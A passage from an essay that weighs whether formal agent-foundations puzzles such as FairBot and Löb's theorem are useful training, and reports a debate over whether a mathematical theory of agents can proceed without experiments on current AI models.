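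In other fields, an exercise can certainly be useful even when nobody needs its result. Medical students practise stitches on bananas, which works because a bad stitch is easy to see and the hand movements are the ones a surgeon uses. The logical puzzles clearly meet the first condition, since mistakes are easy to see. When audiences guessed wrong about Critch's bounded programs, a short proof could correct them. Wrong answers to informal questions about agents can rarely be corrected so clearly.

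The second condition is more doubtful. A proof corrects mathematical mistakes, but it can't show that a model leaves out what made the problem hard. Critics of MIRI thought its researchers were making that kind of mistake, and practice with formal puzzles might make it harder to notice. One critic of the field warned that it is very easy to fall into confirmation bias after stumbling on a mathematical model.

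Supporters of the training rationale also have to explain why people should train on these puzzles in particular. Number theory and writing software that has to pass tests have equally sharp standards. Someone who wants to build safe AI might learn more from working on actual AI systems, and another critic doubted that MIRI had been a place where people systematically gained that kind of hands-on understanding. The obvious reason to prefer FairBot to an exercise in number theory is that FairBot is about agents who predict each other. The puzzles could therefore be useful training even if none of their theorems transfer, but they are better training than the alternatives only if they resemble the real problems in some way.

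In a fair test, people of similar ability would spend a few months either on these puzzles or on ordinary mathematics or machine learning. Judges who didn't know who had done which would then rate how well each person found the flaws in new, informal arguments about agents. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

The researchers' later careers are weaker evidence that the puzzles taught them something. Garrabrant moved from conjectures about proof length to logical induction, and Critch moved from bounded proofs to the design of institutions. But MIRI attracted people who were already very good at mathematics, and they might have done as well after different training. It would be stronger evidence if former puzzle-solvers did better on problems unrelated to proof than equally able people who had never seen Löb's theorem.

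### Mathematics, science or neither

The later debate has been more about whether a mathematical theory of agents can do without experiments than about logic. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his work as neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. He wants to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He believes he already has enough information about agents and only needs to understand it.

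Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. Once people had the right definition of computing, they could prove important results without checking each one against a machine. He suggested that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory if they had needed it to save the world. He also wrote that Alan Turing developed it to build better computers. A reader objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair admitted he wasn't very confident of his version.

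The correction helps the defenders of logic. Hilbert had asked for a procedure to decide which formulas of logic are valid, so a question from inside logic led to a concept that people now use everywhere. Alonzo Church had defined computable functions with a quite different formalism, and his definition covered exactly the same functions as Turing's, which suggests that the concept was general. Models of agents haven't converged like this. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates with its copy, while the reflective-oracle agents of 2015 defect against theirs.

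The critic who wrote the longest reply to Altair argued that such examples are a biased sample, because people remember the few pieces of mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. The critic added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize. The critic also saw no excuse for avoiding tests, since humans are agents of a sort and anyone can cheaply query AI models that are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments by Galileo and Einstein had given science some of its basic concepts. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded only because people went on to check them, and that the purpose of experiments is to rule out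 wrong ideas.

Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which many people criticize for choosing a subject that nobody can test. Altair rejected the comparison. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years, he doesn't have a theory to test yet. That is reasonable for one researcher at an early stage, but it is a weaker defence of the whole field, since work on proof-based agents began around 2010.

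One participant reported a prediction that large language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, the mixture of all computable patterns behind Solomonoff induction. Apparently they do. The participant called the evidence very loose, and it doesn't support the proof-based models because it concerns a theory of learning.

In 2026 a newcomer to agent foundations raised almost the reverse of the streetlight objection, worrying that alignment researchers turn metaphors into formulas before they understand them. The field reminded the newcomer of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who did the same when he wrote his ideas about the self in algebraic symbols. A commenter saw some tension in accusing a field of both too little rigour and too much, but the two faults can occur together. Nobody disputes the five-line proof that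 two FairBots cooperate, yet interpreting "has a proof" as "believes" is a much looser step than any in the proof.

A defender of theory argued that the streetlight criticism applied instead to people who study current AI systems, since nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Even thorough knowledge of current systems wouldn't reveal a hidden danger in later ones, the defender said, and it would be better to spend decades trying to find a way to understand systems that don't exist yet. Others thought that current systems probably do provide information about later ones, because what people build next depends on what they have already built. The defender answered that an AI might invent an entirely new kind of AI.

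Another participant had put the matter more concretely in a talk at a university in Tokyo. Since 2014, researchers had been developing mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 they had had machines that could at least simulate agency. Yet almost nobody seemed to be trying to find out whether ChatGPT does anything like logical induction when it processes a text. The speaker thought it would be exciting either to find that the mathematics describes these systems or to discover why it doesn't.
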